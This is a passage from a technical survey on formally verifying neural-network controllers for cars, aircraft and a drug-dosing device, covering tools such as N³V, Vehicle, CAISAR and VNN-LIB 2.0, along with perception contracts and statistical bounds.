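The collision-avoidance networks are more realistic. They advise a pilot to climb or descend, with a separate network for each previous advisory. Teuber and colleagues reused an envelope and invariant that other researchers had proved safe. The physical model includes the range of vertical speeds that each advisory permits and the minimum acceleration with which the pilot must respond. This is more general than the single fixed pilot rule that the competition's tools used for a similar benchmark. In one counterexample, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then advises the pilot to descend at that rate, and a near-collision follows six seconds later.

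Both safety proofs assume the other aircraft is flying level. When it may climb or descend, the same two networks have counterexamples too. The analysis also leaves out the advisory "clear of conflict", so it wouldn't detect a network that fails to warn the pilot. For the "do not climb" network, linear approximation alone produced false alarms, so the proof depended on the exact checks.

In the third study, a network steers an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. After 1.4 million training steps, it flew 30,000 test steps without a crash. N³V then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space, and in 4.1 hours it confirmed real counterexamples in 72 regions. Each exact check was limited to four seconds, so some of the other regions may be false alarms. The tests had missed the problem because they used random gusts, which very rarely form a dangerous sequence.

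Teuber and colleagues also tried four closed-loop tools from the 2022 competition on the cruise controller, starting from 0.009% of the states that N³V covers. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of driving, and CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR proved nothing. The comparison somewhat favors N³V, because its 124 seconds don't include the work of finding and proving the envelope, which the other tools don't need.

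They then used NNV to check that the system never leaves the invariant within a single period. A successful check would also give a guarantee for unlimited time. But NNV couldn't represent the invariant's curved boundary, so they approximated it and left out the states closest to it, where mistakes are most likely. With one choice of settings, the original network passed the check as well as the retrained one, even though the original causes crashes.

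N³V has verified networks with up to 270 ReLUs. Teuber and colleagues report that earlier work on unlimited-time safety in similar settings handled networks with at most 30 neurons.

### Safe networks that violate the envelope

Like the cross-wind contract, a contract from VerSAILLE is sufficient for safety but not always necessary. A safe network may fail it because the envelope is stricter than safety requires.

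This doesn't happen with the cruise controller. Its envelope forbids an acceleration only if the cars would touch during the period, or if even full braking afterwards could not keep them apart. The system may also start in any state that satisfies the invariant. So if the network violates the contract, there is a starting state from which the cars can crash.

Other envelopes are stricter. Teuber, Ulbrich and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic*, study a car that approaches a stop sign. Their envelope requires full braking whenever the distance to the sign is less than

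v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv),

where v is now the car's speed. The second term is the extra room the car would need if it accelerated fully until the next decision. Suppose v = 10, A = 2, B = 4 and T = 1, in metres and seconds. The car must then brake fully within 29 metres of the sign. At 25 metres it could safely coast for a second, because that uses up 10 metres and the car needs only 12.5 more to stop. A network that coasts there would fail the contract, although nothing is wrong with its decision.

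A network may also violate the contract only in states that the system never reaches under its control. The invariant covers every state that the envelope's permitted actions can lead to, and a particular network may lead to a much smaller set.

A failed check therefore needs further examination. For each of the six collision-avoidance networks that failed, Teuber and colleagues give at least one concrete flight that ends in a near-collision, so these networks are indeed unsafe. But the 49,428 regions found for one of them are regions where it violates the envelope, and these violations may not all lead to collisions.

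If the counterexamples are harmless, someone can prove a more permissive envelope. For the stop sign, adding a separate condition for coasting would be enough. Proving one for a complicated system may be a research project, although tools such as CESAR can now construct some envelopes automatically. Closed-loop reachability analysis doesn't have this problem because it tracks the actual network's behavior.

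### Proving a drive one segment at a time

*Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) derives a guarantee with no time limit from closed-loop analyses of short periods, without an envelope. Its example is a simulated F1/10 car, a small autonomous racing car, on a track 1.5 metres wide. The tracks consist of five kinds of segment: straights, left and right 90-degree turns, and left and right 120-degree turns. Each kind has its own separately trained network.

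Each kind of segment has a pre-region, which contains the states in which the car may enter, and a post-region, which contains those in which it may leave. The proof has two parts:

1. From every state in a segment's pre-region, the car reaches the post-region without touching a wall.
2. Every state in a post-region leads into the pre-region of whichever segment comes next.

Induction over segments then shows that the car can drive any track made from these pieces, in any order and of any length. Verisig, an earlier version of the reachability tool in the previous section, handles the first part. It only has to follow the car through one segment at a time, so errors don't build up over a whole lap.

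The regions are hard to choose by hand, so an algorithm proposes them. It simulates the car from random states. The pre-region must exclude the starting state of any run that hits a wall, and the post-region must include the final state of any run that gets through. The algorithm then computes the smallest boxes that agree with all the runs. Simulation can't prove that the boxes are right, so Verisig still has to. Ivanov and colleagues had to repeat the whole procedure three or four times, with different training rewards, before the proof succeeded.

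The car senses only the distances to the walls, which may not be enough to identify the kind of segment it is in, so another network predicts the segment and selects the controller. The proof doesn't assume that this prediction is correct. At the start of a sharp turn, for instance, the corner may be out of the sensor's range, so the car may use the controller for straights at first. Verisig has to show that the car gets through the turn anyway. The difficulty of verification grows exponentially with the number of distance readings, so the model uses 21 instead of the real sensor's 1,081. The controllers have two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

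This approach doesn't reject a network for violating a cautious rule, because the regions are fitted to what the trained networks do. But after retraining, both the regions and the reachability proofs may have to change, whereas VerSAILLE's envelope stays the same. Ivanov and colleagues prove that the car avoids the walls and finishes each segment, while VerSAILLE proves only safety, so a cruise controller that always brakes fully would pass.

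### Adding the controller's real code

VerSAILLE's proofs express the surrounding program s in dL, where every variable is a real number. Deployed controllers are written in languages such as Java, where integers overflow and objects share memory. KeY, a theorem prover for Java, can reason about overflow and shared objects but not about differential equations.

*Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* gives a general way to combine two such logics. The combined state is a pair, with one half for each language, and a program may mix steps from both in sequences, choices and loops. In the stop-sign example, the Java code stores distance, speed and acceleration as whole numbers of hundredths. With the Java variables renamed, the whole system is:

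```
( controller;                                   # Java
  a := *; ?(acc = 100·a);                       # copy the command to the physics
  plant;                                        # differential equations
  dist := *; speed := *;                        # copy the measurements back
  ?(dist = round(100·(s − x)) and speed = round(100·v))
)*
```

Here s is the position of the sign and x is the position of the car. The two languages communicate as in the mirror program. Havoc gives a variable every possible value, and a test keeps only the value that matches the other half of the state.

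The proof reuses existing results. KeY proves that the Java method brakes when it should and that its arithmetic is correct even with overflow. KeYmaera X proves that the car stays behind the sign if the controller brakes in time. A rule of the combined logic lets the proof use both theorems unchanged, and a loop invariant joins them to show that x never exceeds s, for any number of rounds.

Since the conversion between units is part of the formula, the proof fails if the two halves don't fit together. The Java code, for example, allows for rounding by adding 1 to the speed and subtracting 1 from the distance before it decides whether to brake. With separate contracts, someone has to justify this allowance outside both logics. The researchers proved in Isabelle that all their rules are sound. They also showed that, under some technical conditions, the combined logic is as complete as its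 parts, meaning that the rules can derive every true statement about the mixed programs, given the true facts about the underlying numbers and data.

The stop-sign system contains no neural network, but a VerSAILLE mirror is an ordinary dL program, so in principle it could be added as a third component alongside the Java code and the physics. N³V or another verifier would then supply the proof about the network.

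## Stating a contract once and translating it for every tool

With VerSAILLE, people must join the proof about the physics to the proof about the network by hand. It is easy to make mistakes in this step because the two proofs describe the same call in different terms. The program uses metres, advisories and yes/no answers, while the network uses lists of numbers without units. Vehicle, the contract language behind the cross-wind example, automates this step. An engineer writes the contract once, in the program's terms, and a compiler translates it for the training software, the network verifier and the theorem prover.

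### Three lemmas

Daggitt and colleagues state the three parts of the car's proof as general lemmas. Here, System is the system property, Contract is the condition on whatever function the program calls, expressed in the program's units, and Network is the network contract.

1. Network lemma: Network(f).
2. Embedding lemma: for every network g, Network(g) ⇒ Contract(u∘g∘e).
3. Program lemma: for every function h, Contract(h) ⇒ System(s(h)).

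To combine them, we substitute f for g in the embedding lemma, which gives Contract(u∘f∘e). We then substitute u∘f∘e for h in the program lemma, which gives System(s(u∘f∘e)).

The program lemma holds for any function h, including a hand-written controller. If the team changes how e scales the readings, it must redo the embedding and network lemmas, but not the program lemma.

### The embedding gap

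Network verifiers suit the network lemma, and theorem provers suit the program lemma. Daggitt and colleagues say that neither kind of tool suits the embedding lemma, and they call the lack of a practical method for proving it the embedding gap.

A network verifier handles real numbers and mostly linear conditions, but the program's values may include categories and switches, and e and u may contain any computation. Even a simple u changes the form of a contract. In ACAS Xu, u picks the advisory with the lowest score, so "the advice is not *clear of conflict*" has to become "at least one of the other four scores is lower than the score for *clear of conflict*". The verifier checks only the translated condition, so it cannot detect a mistake in the translation.

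A theorem prover can express e, u and both contracts, but the user would have to write the network contract in the prover and reason about it there. That contract has a variable for every network input. The car's network has two inputs, but other networks have tens of thousands, none of which means anything on its own.

Cordeiro and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong, in which a program's input is either Yes or No and e encodes these values as 0 and 1. The exact condition on the network's input is "x = 0 or x = 1", but every "or" makes verification take much more computation. With 20 such inputs, there are more than a million combinations. The most common solution is to relax the condition to 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, which also admits values like 0.97 that represent neither Yes nor No.

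The relaxation is sound, since a property that holds for everything between 0 and 1 holds at both ends. But it loses precision. Suppose the network's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1, and the contract requires an output below 0.5. The network meets the contract for Yes and for No, yet the verifier returns the counterexample x = 0.5. The person who reads this result has to know the encoding to see that it is harmless. (The logical-formula benchmark in VNN-COMP avoids the problem by building the restriction into the network.)

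People usually write the contract three times, once each for training, the verifier and the prover, and judge informally that the versions agree. But Cordeiro and colleagues report that earlier research found mismatches between what networks were trained for and what verifiers checked, even for robustness.

### Translating the car's contract by hand

The car's contract applies to readings x and y between −3.25 and 3.25 metres and requires |c + 2x − y| < 1.25. The network receives a = (x + 4)/8 and b = (y + 4)/8, and u leaves its output unchanged, so c = f(a, b). The translation takes three steps:

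1. Scale the limits. (−3.25 + 4)/8 = 0.09375 and (3.25 + 4)/8 = 0.90625, so a and b each lie between these two numbers.
2. Express the readings in terms of the network's inputs: x = 8a − 4 and y = 8b − 4.
3. Substitute. 2x − y = 16a − 8 − 8b + 4 = 16a − 8b − 4, so the network contract is |f(a, b) + 16a − 8b − 4| < 1.25.

A verifier searches for inputs that violate the contract, which are those where f(a, b) + 16a − 8b is either at most 2.75 or at least 5.25. Each case is a separate query over the same range of inputs, and the contract holds if neither query has a solution.

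Suppose the person doing this algebra believes e divides by 10 instead of 8. The query then covers inputs from 0.075 to 0.725 and requires |f(a, b) + 20a − 10b − 4| < 1.25. The outcome depends on how the team trained the network.

If training used the correct scaling, the verifier rejects a good network. An ideal network computes 4 − 16a + 8b, and at a = 0.725 and b = 0.075 the expression inside the bars equals 2.75. The team loses time looking for a fault in the network, but nobody is in danger.

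If the training team copied the same wrong formula, the network may learn 4 − 20a + 10b, which passes the query. The car's code still divides by 8, so in metres the network's correction is −1 − 2.5x + 1.25y. With a perfect sensor and gusts of 1, −1, 1 and −1, the car's positions are 1, −2.5, 1.5 and −3.375. It leaves the road on the fourth step, even though the program proof and the verifier's result are both correct.

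### One specification in Vehicle

In Vehicle the engineer writes the scaling and the contract in metres. Slightly simplified, the car's specification is:

```
@network
controller : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

scaled r   = foreach i . (r ! i + 4) / 8
inRange r  = forall i . -3.25 <= r ! i <= 3.25
corrects r = let c = controller (scaled r) ! 0 in
             -1.25 < c + 2 * (r ! 0) - (r ! 1) < 1.25

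@property
safe = forall r . inRange r => corrects r
```

A tensor is an array of numbers, and `r ! 0` is its first entry, here the current reading. The `@network` line gives only the network's type, which is two numbers in and one out. The engineer supplies the trained network as a file when running the compiler. A specification can likewise refer to a dataset or a parameter whose value the engineer supplies later.

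Vehicle's types include the sizes of tensors. If the engineer passed three readings to this network, or asked for its second output, the type-checker would report the mistake before verification. But the type-checker's main purpose is to help with translation. The compiler runs it several times with different rules, because each tool accepts different specifications.

The compiler has to remove the readings in metres from queries for the network verifier Marabou, leaving only the network's inputs and outputs. It solves the scaling equations for the readings and substitutes the results, as in the hand translation. When it has only inequalities, it uses Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes a variable by requiring each of its lower bounds to be no greater than each of its upper bounds. Daggitt and colleagues print the two queries that Vehicle generates for the car, which match the ones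 above. If Marabou finds a violation, Vehicle converts it back to metres. For example, a counterexample at a = 0.5 and b = 0.25 becomes readings of 0 and −2 metres, which an engineer who knows nothing about the network can understand.

Marabou accepts only linear conditions and can only search for values that satisfy them. Vehicle therefore rejects a specification that multiplies two unknowns or that mixes "for all" with "there exists". Some specifications run to more than 300 lines, so the problem can be hard to find by eye. To explain the rejection, the compiler replaces the ordinary types with labels such as "linear", runs the type-checker again, and uses the type-checker's inferences to trace the source of the problem.

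For training, Vehicle translates the contract into a loss function, whose value training tries to reduce. The loss should be low where the contract holds and, where it fails, grow with the size of the violation. For readings of 1 and then 2, which predict a position of 3, a correction of −2 meets the contract. With no correction, the prediction is 1.75 over the limit, and a simple loss function would return 1.75. Vehicle offers five ways to do this translation, which differ in how they score and combine conditions. None guarantees that the trained network meets the contract, so the verifier still has to check it.

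Theorem provers such as Agda and Rocq distinguish true-or-false values that can be computed from statements to be proved. The condition in an "if" must be computable. The prover can't compute whether a statement holds for all readings, because there are infinitely many readings and the prover doesn't contain the network. Vehicle's users write both kinds of expression the same way, and the type-checker works out which kind each one has to be. If a helper function is used both ways, the compiler generates two versions of it.

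All the translations start from the same definition of `scaled`, so a wrong constant can no longer appear in only one of them. But Vehicle doesn't read the car's own code, so somebody still has to check that the code also divides by 8.

### Four theorem provers

Vehicle originally exported contracts only to Agda. In 2026, Daggitt and colleagues added an intermediate language, so that supporting a new prover requires only a short final translation. They connected Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and could then carry out the car's proof in each prover.

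| | Agda | Rocq | Isabelle/HOL | Imandra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the contract | Fractions | Reals | Reals | Reals |
| Translation code in Vehicle, lines | 772 | 720 | 981 | 862 |
| New library code in the prover, lines | 396 | 1,158 | 178 | 1,739 |
| How the contract enters the proof | Result that Vehicle vouches for | Axiom | Local assumption | Axiom |
| Integration with Vehicle's stored results | Yes | Yes | No | No |

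Adding a prover to Vehicle takes little code compared with the roughly 64,000 lines that handle training and verification. Most of the new library code defines tensors, which only Isabelle/HOL already had.

The car is an easy test of this approach, because its proof needs only simple arithmetic and induction. The choice of prover matters more for harder systems. Agda's standard library has no differential equations, and Imandra's lacks limits, derivatives, and functions such as the exponential. Rocq has large libraries for all of these except a general theory of differential equations, and Daggitt and colleagues used it for a second case study.

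### A device that doses an antibiotic

The device gives a patient the antibiotic vancomycin at regular intervals. A network chooses each dose based on the drug's current concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The system property is that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the device gives.

The model treats the body as a single pool of blood with volume V. The drug enters the blood at a rate k_a and leaves it at a rate k_e. A single dose D contributes the following concentration after time t:

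C(D, t) = D · k_a / (V(k_a − k_e)) · (exp(−k_e t) − exp(−k_a t)).

This rises to a peak at time t* = ln(k_a/k_e) / (k_a − k_e) and then falls. The contract requires that, for every allowed set of inputs,

current concentration + C(dose, t*) ≤ limit.

The proof is by induction over the doses:

1. The interval between doses is at least t*, so when the device gives a new dose, every earlier one has passed its peak.
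2. From then on, the earlier doses together contribute no more than the concentration that the network has just seen.
3. The new dose contributes at most C(dose, t*).
4. By the contract, the two together stay within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies again.

A network verifier can't work with exponentials and logarithms, so the specification replaces them with decimal bounds. For one set of constants (k_a = 4.5, k_e = 3.5, V = 10 and a limit of 30), one exponential at time t* lies between 0.4149 and 0.415, and the other between 0.3227 and 0.3228. The contract then becomes linear and requires the concentration plus about 0.0415 times the dose to be at most 30. At a concentration of 20, the network may give a dose of up to about 240. Rocq proves that the decimal bounds are correct, and Marabou, the network verifier, checks the linear condition.

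Daggitt and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons on the specification, and Marabou verified it. The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long. They believe it is the first proof in a general-purpose theorem prover that a continuous system with a neural controller is safe for unlimited time. (KeYmaera X, which VerSAILLE uses, is specialised for physical systems.)

The result is little evidence that the device would be useful. The contract sets only an upper limit on doses, so a network that gives almost nothing would satisfy it. Daggitt and colleagues built this network to show that the contract can be met, and did not test it on patients' data. With the constants above and the same file's interval of two time units between doses, each dose's contribution falls below 1% of its peak before the next dose, so doses hardly accumulate. The Rocq proof also covers other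 constants, including some for which accumulation would be a danger.

The case study also shows how a verifier's limits can change a contract. Marabou can't search for strict inequalities, so it can't look directly for a total above 30. It can look for a total of at least 30 if the contract requires the total to stay strictly below 30, but no dose can meet that requirement when the concentration is already 30. The file that Vehicle generated for Rocq therefore requires the total to stay below 30 for concentrations up to 29.7, and the dose to be below 0.001 for concentrations from there to 30. At a concentration of exactly 30, such a dose could raise the peak to about 30.00004. The excess is medically irrelevant, but a proof from the printed conditions would have to allow for it.

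### What the theorem prover accepts on trust

In these proofs the prover checks only the program lemma. The contract that Vehicle exports for the car is already in metres, so the prover accepts Contract(u∘f∘e) as a whole. It sees neither the network's weights nor the embedding lemma, and it relies on several things outside its control:

- Marabou must be right that no violation exists.
- Vehicle must have translated the specification into queries correctly. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that this translation is sound, and that the queries and the training loss are logically equivalent in a general sense. The compiler itself is a large Haskell program, and these proofs concern a formal model of it.
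- Vehicle must have exported the same contract that it verified. The 2026 paper gives a written proof that the translation into the intermediate language preserves meaning, assuming that the type-checker and two other compiler stages work correctly. No machine-checked proof covers the export.
- The network file must be the one that Marabou checked.

Vehicle stores its results with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the network file's contents. Whenever Agda checks the proof, it calls Vehicle to compare the stored hash with the current file's. If someone retrains the network, the hash changes and the proof fails until the new network passes verification. Agda doesn't have to run Marabou each time, which matters because its users recheck their work several times a minute. Isabelle/HOL and Imandra lack this connection, so they would go on accepting the old contract after retraining. For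 Rocq, Daggitt and colleagues list the connection as present, but the file they print for the car contains a plain axiom and no reference to the stored results.

An axiom is also riskier than an assumption. If a bug let through a contract that no function can meet, anyone could use the axiom to prove any statement, including 0 = 1. Isabelle/HOL avoids this by making the contract an assumption within a limited context, called a locale. The theorem is then "any controller that meets the contract keeps the car on the road". It remains true even if no controller can meet the contract, although it would then not apply to any real car.

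Daggitt and colleagues considered putting the network and the verifier inside the prover, which would remove most of this trust, but decided this was infeasible. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has about 3,500 operators, whereas earlier attempts to represent trained networks in Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra supported three and still scaled poorly. They hope instead that verifiers will produce certificates that a prover can check. Vehicle's contracts also assume exact real arithmetic, so they don't guarantee that the running network behaves like the verified one.

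### CAISAR

CAISAR is the other main attempt at a higher-level language for network contracts. Developers of CAISAR and Vehicle co-wrote the comparison by Cordeiro and colleagues. CAISAR builds on WhyML, an existing language for verifying ordinary programs, and adds types for vectors, networks and datasets. Like Vehicle, it lets the engineer name a condition once and reuse it, and refer to a dataset without copying it into the specification. A robustness property of an image classifier takes a few dozen lines in either language and a couple of thousand in the format that verifiers read.

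CAISAR can send one specification to many network verifiers and let several of them work together, while Vehicle relies on Marabou alone. A team whose problem Marabou can't solve might do better with CAISAR. But CAISAR doesn't export contracts to theorem provers or generate training losses, and Cordeiro and colleagues credit only Vehicle with addressing the embedding gap. CAISAR's types also omit tensor sizes, so it can't catch a mismatched input as early as Vehicle does.

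### A common format for the verifiers

Most network verifiers read queries in a shared format called VNN-LIB, which VNN-COMP also uses. A query lists conditions on a network's inputs and outputs, and the network itself is in a separate file, usually in ONNX format. The query is written in the network's units, so VNN-LIB doesn't close the embedding gap. Every higher-level language has to translate into something like VNN-LIB, and the translation can only be correct if the query has a definite meaning.

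In version 1.0 it had none. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, point out that the old standard never formally defined which queries are well formed or what they ask. They found several consequences in practice:

- Developers of different verifiers had implemented incompatible variants of the language.
- A query could refer to only one network with one input and one output. To compare two networks, people merged them into a single file. The verifier then couldn't reuse what it had learned about one copy for the other, and the file it checked wasn't the one that would run.
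- A query couldn't specify a number type, so it left open whether the verifier should take rounding into account.
- People sometimes left out the version of ONNX when they described a verification task, although the meaning of the network file depends on it.

Version 2.0 adds declarations for the networks. After a line with the version number, the car's query could look like this:

```
(declare-network f
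  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.09375) (<= X[0] 0.90625)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.09375) (<= X[1] 0.90625)))
(assert (or (<= (+ Y[0] (* 16.0 X[0]) (* -8.0 X[1])) 2.75)
            (>= (+ Y[0] (* 16.0 X[0]) (* -8.0 X[1])) 5.25)))
```

The standard defines the question as whether, given the network files, any inputs make all the assertions true at once. Here such inputs would violate the contract, so the answer "unsatisfiable" amounts to a proof that the contract holds.

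A query can now declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and refer to values inside a network. It can also state that two declarations use the same file, or that two networks have the same structure with different weights. For example, an engineer might want to prove that a higher current reading never leads to a higher correction. The proof has to compare two runs of one network, so the query declares the network twice and marks the second declaration as equal to the first. The verifier can then apply any bounds it finds for one run to the other.

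ONNX made it difficult to define what a query means. It has no formal semantics of its own, and it keeps changing. Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB relative to what they call a network theory, a list of the things that any network format has to supply:

- the available number types and the values each one contains
- what counts as a tensor, a network file and a reference to a value inside a network
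- which files fit a declaration with given types and sizes, and which have the same structure
- the function that a file computes
- how addition, multiplication and comparison work.

The rest of the standard uses only these. When a new version of ONNX adds a number type, someone has to update the network theory, but VNN-LIB stays the same.

The theory can change a query's answer. For example, when X[0] is 0.1, X[0] + 0.2 ≤ 0.3 is true for real numbers but false in standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, where the sum rounds to slightly more than 0.3.

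Most verifiers reason about real numbers, so a standard that excluded these verifiers would have had few users. Roy and colleagues instead introduced the type `real`, which the car's query uses. By choosing it, the engineer explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding and accepts that the result may not hold for the network as it runs. This doesn't make the verifier's reasoning any sounder, but anyone who reads the query can see the assumption.

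The definition specifies how a query's answer follows from the function that a network file computes, but it still can't settle which function that is until someone formally defines what ONNX files compute. Roy and colleagues have checked the standard's internal consistency by formalising it in Agda, and they provide a parser and type-checker in C++. They report that the teams behind several leading verifiers have committed to supporting version 2.0, and they planned benchmarks in the new format for VNN-COMP 2026.

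Wider support for VNN-LIB 2.0 would also help Vehicle handle nonlinear contracts. Vehicle's language can already express polynomial conditions like those that VerSAILLE derives, but Marabou can't check them. N³V can, but Daggitt and colleagues won't connect it to Vehicle until it supports VNN-LIB 2.0, so they haven't yet translated the closed-loop competition's benchmarks into Vehicle.

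## When the network reads images or other sensor data

Vehicle can translate the cross-wind car's contract because the embedding e is a formula, (x + 4)/8. If the car instead had a camera and the network estimated the car's position from the picture, e would be the whole process that turns the scene on the road into pixels, including the effects of weather, skid marks and dirt on the lens. Nobody has a formula for that process.

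The contract in metres is still easy to write. It might require the estimate to be within 0.25 metres of the true position, which is what the earlier proof assumed about the sensor. The network contract is harder to write, because a network verifier needs a precondition on the pixels. For a pedestrian detector, that precondition would have to be true of every pixel array that shows a pedestrian and false of every other array. Such a formula could be used instead of the network. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, describe the same obstacle for an aircraft that steers by camera, where they would have to define all the images that look like a runway.

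Verifying robustness to small pixel changes would cover noise, but Katz and colleagues point out that it misses changes such as different lighting or skid marks. The main substitutes for a real precondition either constrain the network's estimates and leave out the images, or use a model or sample in place of the real images.

### Perception contracts

How wrong may an estimate be? Suppose the road again ends 3 metres from the centre, and at each step the program moves the car back by half of its estimated distance from the centre. If the true position is p and the estimate is q, the next position is p − q/2. The car stays on the road if

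2(p − 3) ≤ q ≤ 2(p + 3).

In the middle of the road, any estimate from −6 to 6 is safe. At the right-hand edge, where p = 3, the estimate has to be between 0 and 12. It can be up to 9 metres too large but only 3 metres too small, because a lower estimate would place the car on the wrong side of the road. A single error limit for all positions would therefore have to be 3 metres, and it would reject a network that is sometimes wrong by 5 metres in the middle, where such an error is harmless.

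*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a general method. The method starts from an invariant that proves the system safe when perception is perfect. A perception contract is a set of pairs of a true value and an estimate. A pair may be in the contract only if acting on the estimate preserves the invariant in every state that satisfies the invariant and has that true value. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) writes the contract as a function M that gives a set of possible outputs for each true state x. An analysis of the closed loop can then use M(x) in place of the camera and the network. If every estimate lies in M(x), the invariant holds after every step, so the system is safe for unlimited time.

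A network's errors are irregular, and Astorga and colleagues doubt that a person could write a contract that fits them. Their tool searches for one:

1. Run the network on images for which the true values are known, and collect the pairs.
2. Let a learning program propose a decision tree that accepts the pairs that preserve the invariant.
3. Let an optimisation solver look for a pair that the tree accepts but that breaks the invariant.
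4. If it finds one, add it to the examples and return to step 2.

They tested this on a simulated electric vehicle that follows a lane using a network called LaneNet. They generated 24,144 images from random positions and headings, on three roads and in two lighting conditions, and divided the states into 40 regions. Their first invariant required the vehicle to get closer to the centre, or better aligned with it, at every step. This was too strict because a tiny error near the centre line can put the vehicle on the wrong side of it. After they relaxed the invariant near the centre, every image in 30 of the regions led to a safe action. For speeds between 2.5 and 3 metres per second, the tool found contracts for all 30 regions. For the other 10, it found contracts that accept only the safe estimates.

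In 800 new simulated drives, the contracts classified 99.89% of the pairs correctly in the safe regions and 88.57% in the others. These figures measure how well the contract separates safe from unsafe estimates, not how often the network meets it. A correct contract never accepts a dangerous estimate, so its mistakes should be harmless estimates that it rejects. (In some cases the solver returned only false counterexamples, and the researchers accepted the contract without a complete proof.)

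The network itself is unsafe when the vehicle is at the edge of the road and facing outwards, where even some of the training images lead it off the road. In the safe regions, nobody can prove that the network meets its contract, because that would again require a description of the images, but people can test it wherever they can measure the vehicle's true position. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, generalise the method and use it to find the range of environmental conditions in which a vision-based system, such as one that lands an aircraft, remains stable.

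### The weakest assumption on the network

The 2018 traffic-light argument by Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu had a gap because nobody had shown that every image of a red light lies in a verified region. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses the rest of the system without the network and computes a condition on the network's outputs instead of trying to describe the images. This condition is the weakest assumption, which means the system is safe exactly when the network meets it.

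Their example is an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates its distance from the line and its heading from a camera image. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it. In the simplest model, the aircraft is in the left, middle or right part of the taxiway and is heading left, straight or right, which gives nine possible estimates. The computation works like this:

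1. Build a state machine of the controller and the aircraft in which the network may return any of the nine estimates at any time.
2. Mark the states in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned too far.
3. Work backwards and mark every state from which the system can reach one of these before the network's next estimate.
4. Remove the marked states. The remaining machine specifies which estimates are acceptable at each point.

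For example, suppose the aircraft is on the right and heading right, so it must now turn left. The controller turns left if it receives the correct estimate or either of two wrong ones, "middle, heading right" and "right, heading straight". The network may return any of these three, but each of the other six leads to a violation. Păsăreanu's industrial partner uses such conditions to help work out what to require of the network.

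An aircraft's true position isn't available at run time, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also compute an assumption that refers only to the sequence of estimates. For the nine-estimate model, this assumption has seven states, one for each combination of position and heading that the aircraft can safely reach. It works well because the modelled aircraft starts in a known position and moves exactly as commanded, so the past estimates determine where it is. If the model also allowed for wind or a slippery surface, the aircraft could be in different places after the same estimates, and the assumption would have to be stricter. In some systems, no condition on the estimates alone is enough to guarantee safety.

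The method can handle finer models. With 101 positions, the network has 303 possible outputs, and the tool computed an assumption with 301 states in 82 seconds on a laptop. The assumption doesn't depend on any particular network, so retraining leaves it unchanged, whereas a perception contract is fitted to one network's errors. But the assumption is only as accurate as the finite model of the controller and the aircraft, and computing it doesn't establish whether TaxiNet satisfies it. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider such a proof infeasible and suggest using the assumption for testing, for training or as a runtime monitor.

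### A generator in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues do use a network verifier on the same kind of task. They train a second network, g, to draw the picture the camera would take, and then verify f∘g, which takes a state and returns the estimates that set the steering. Here g stands in for the unknown embedding e. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, the aircraft's heading, and two numbers that represent whatever else changes the picture, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. A precondition on these four numbers is easy to write.

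The researchers trained g using a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images and a second classifies images as real or generated. The first is trained to produce images that the second classifies as real. The 10,000 training images came from a flight simulator, showed one 200-metre stretch of runway, and were reduced to 8 × 16 grey pixels. This generator was too complex for the verifier, so the researchers trained a simpler ReLU network to imitate it.

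They divided the states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angle over every state in the cell and every value of the two extra numbers. From these bounds they computed which cells the aircraft could enter next. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error never leaves the runway. If the heading is within 10 degrees of the centre line, the reachable set shrinks to a small region near the middle within 16 seconds and then stops changing, which means that this guarantee has no time limit.

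All of this holds only for images that g can produce. For a given state, g has two numbers to vary, so its images form a two-dimensional sheet in a 128-dimensional space. A real image almost never lies on that sheet, so Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one. These distances were clearly shorter for their generator than for a rival version that drew only the gaps between the dashes. But a short distance doesn't guarantee that the controller's output will be similar for the real and generated images. A proof would also have to show that the network is robust around every generated image, out to at least the measured distance. Katz and colleagues leave combining the generator with noise to future work.

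The images are also much simpler than a camera's. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes that the originals were 200 × 360 colour images, which have 216,000 numbers each instead of 128. Since the training images show one stretch of one runway, the proof doesn't cover other airports, weather or times of day.

### Bounds from sampled scenes

The remaining substitute is to sample scenes at random and calculate what the results imply. If n independent scenes all pass, then with confidence c the probability of passing is at least

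(1 − c)^(1/n).

If n tests in a row pass, one can calculate a lower bound on the probability of passing, with confidence c. If the true probability were below this bound, n passes in a row would have had a probability below 1 − c. After 1,000 passes, for example, one can say with 99% confidence that the probability of passing is at least 99.54%. Here, 99% confidence means that if many teams repeated the procedure, at least 99% would get a correct bound.

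Conformal prediction, a related method, bounds the size of an error. For example, given 999 images with known positions, it calculates the network's error on each and sorts the errors. For a new image from the same distribution, there is at least a 99% probability that the error is no larger than the 990th smallest of these. The method requires no assumptions about how the network works.

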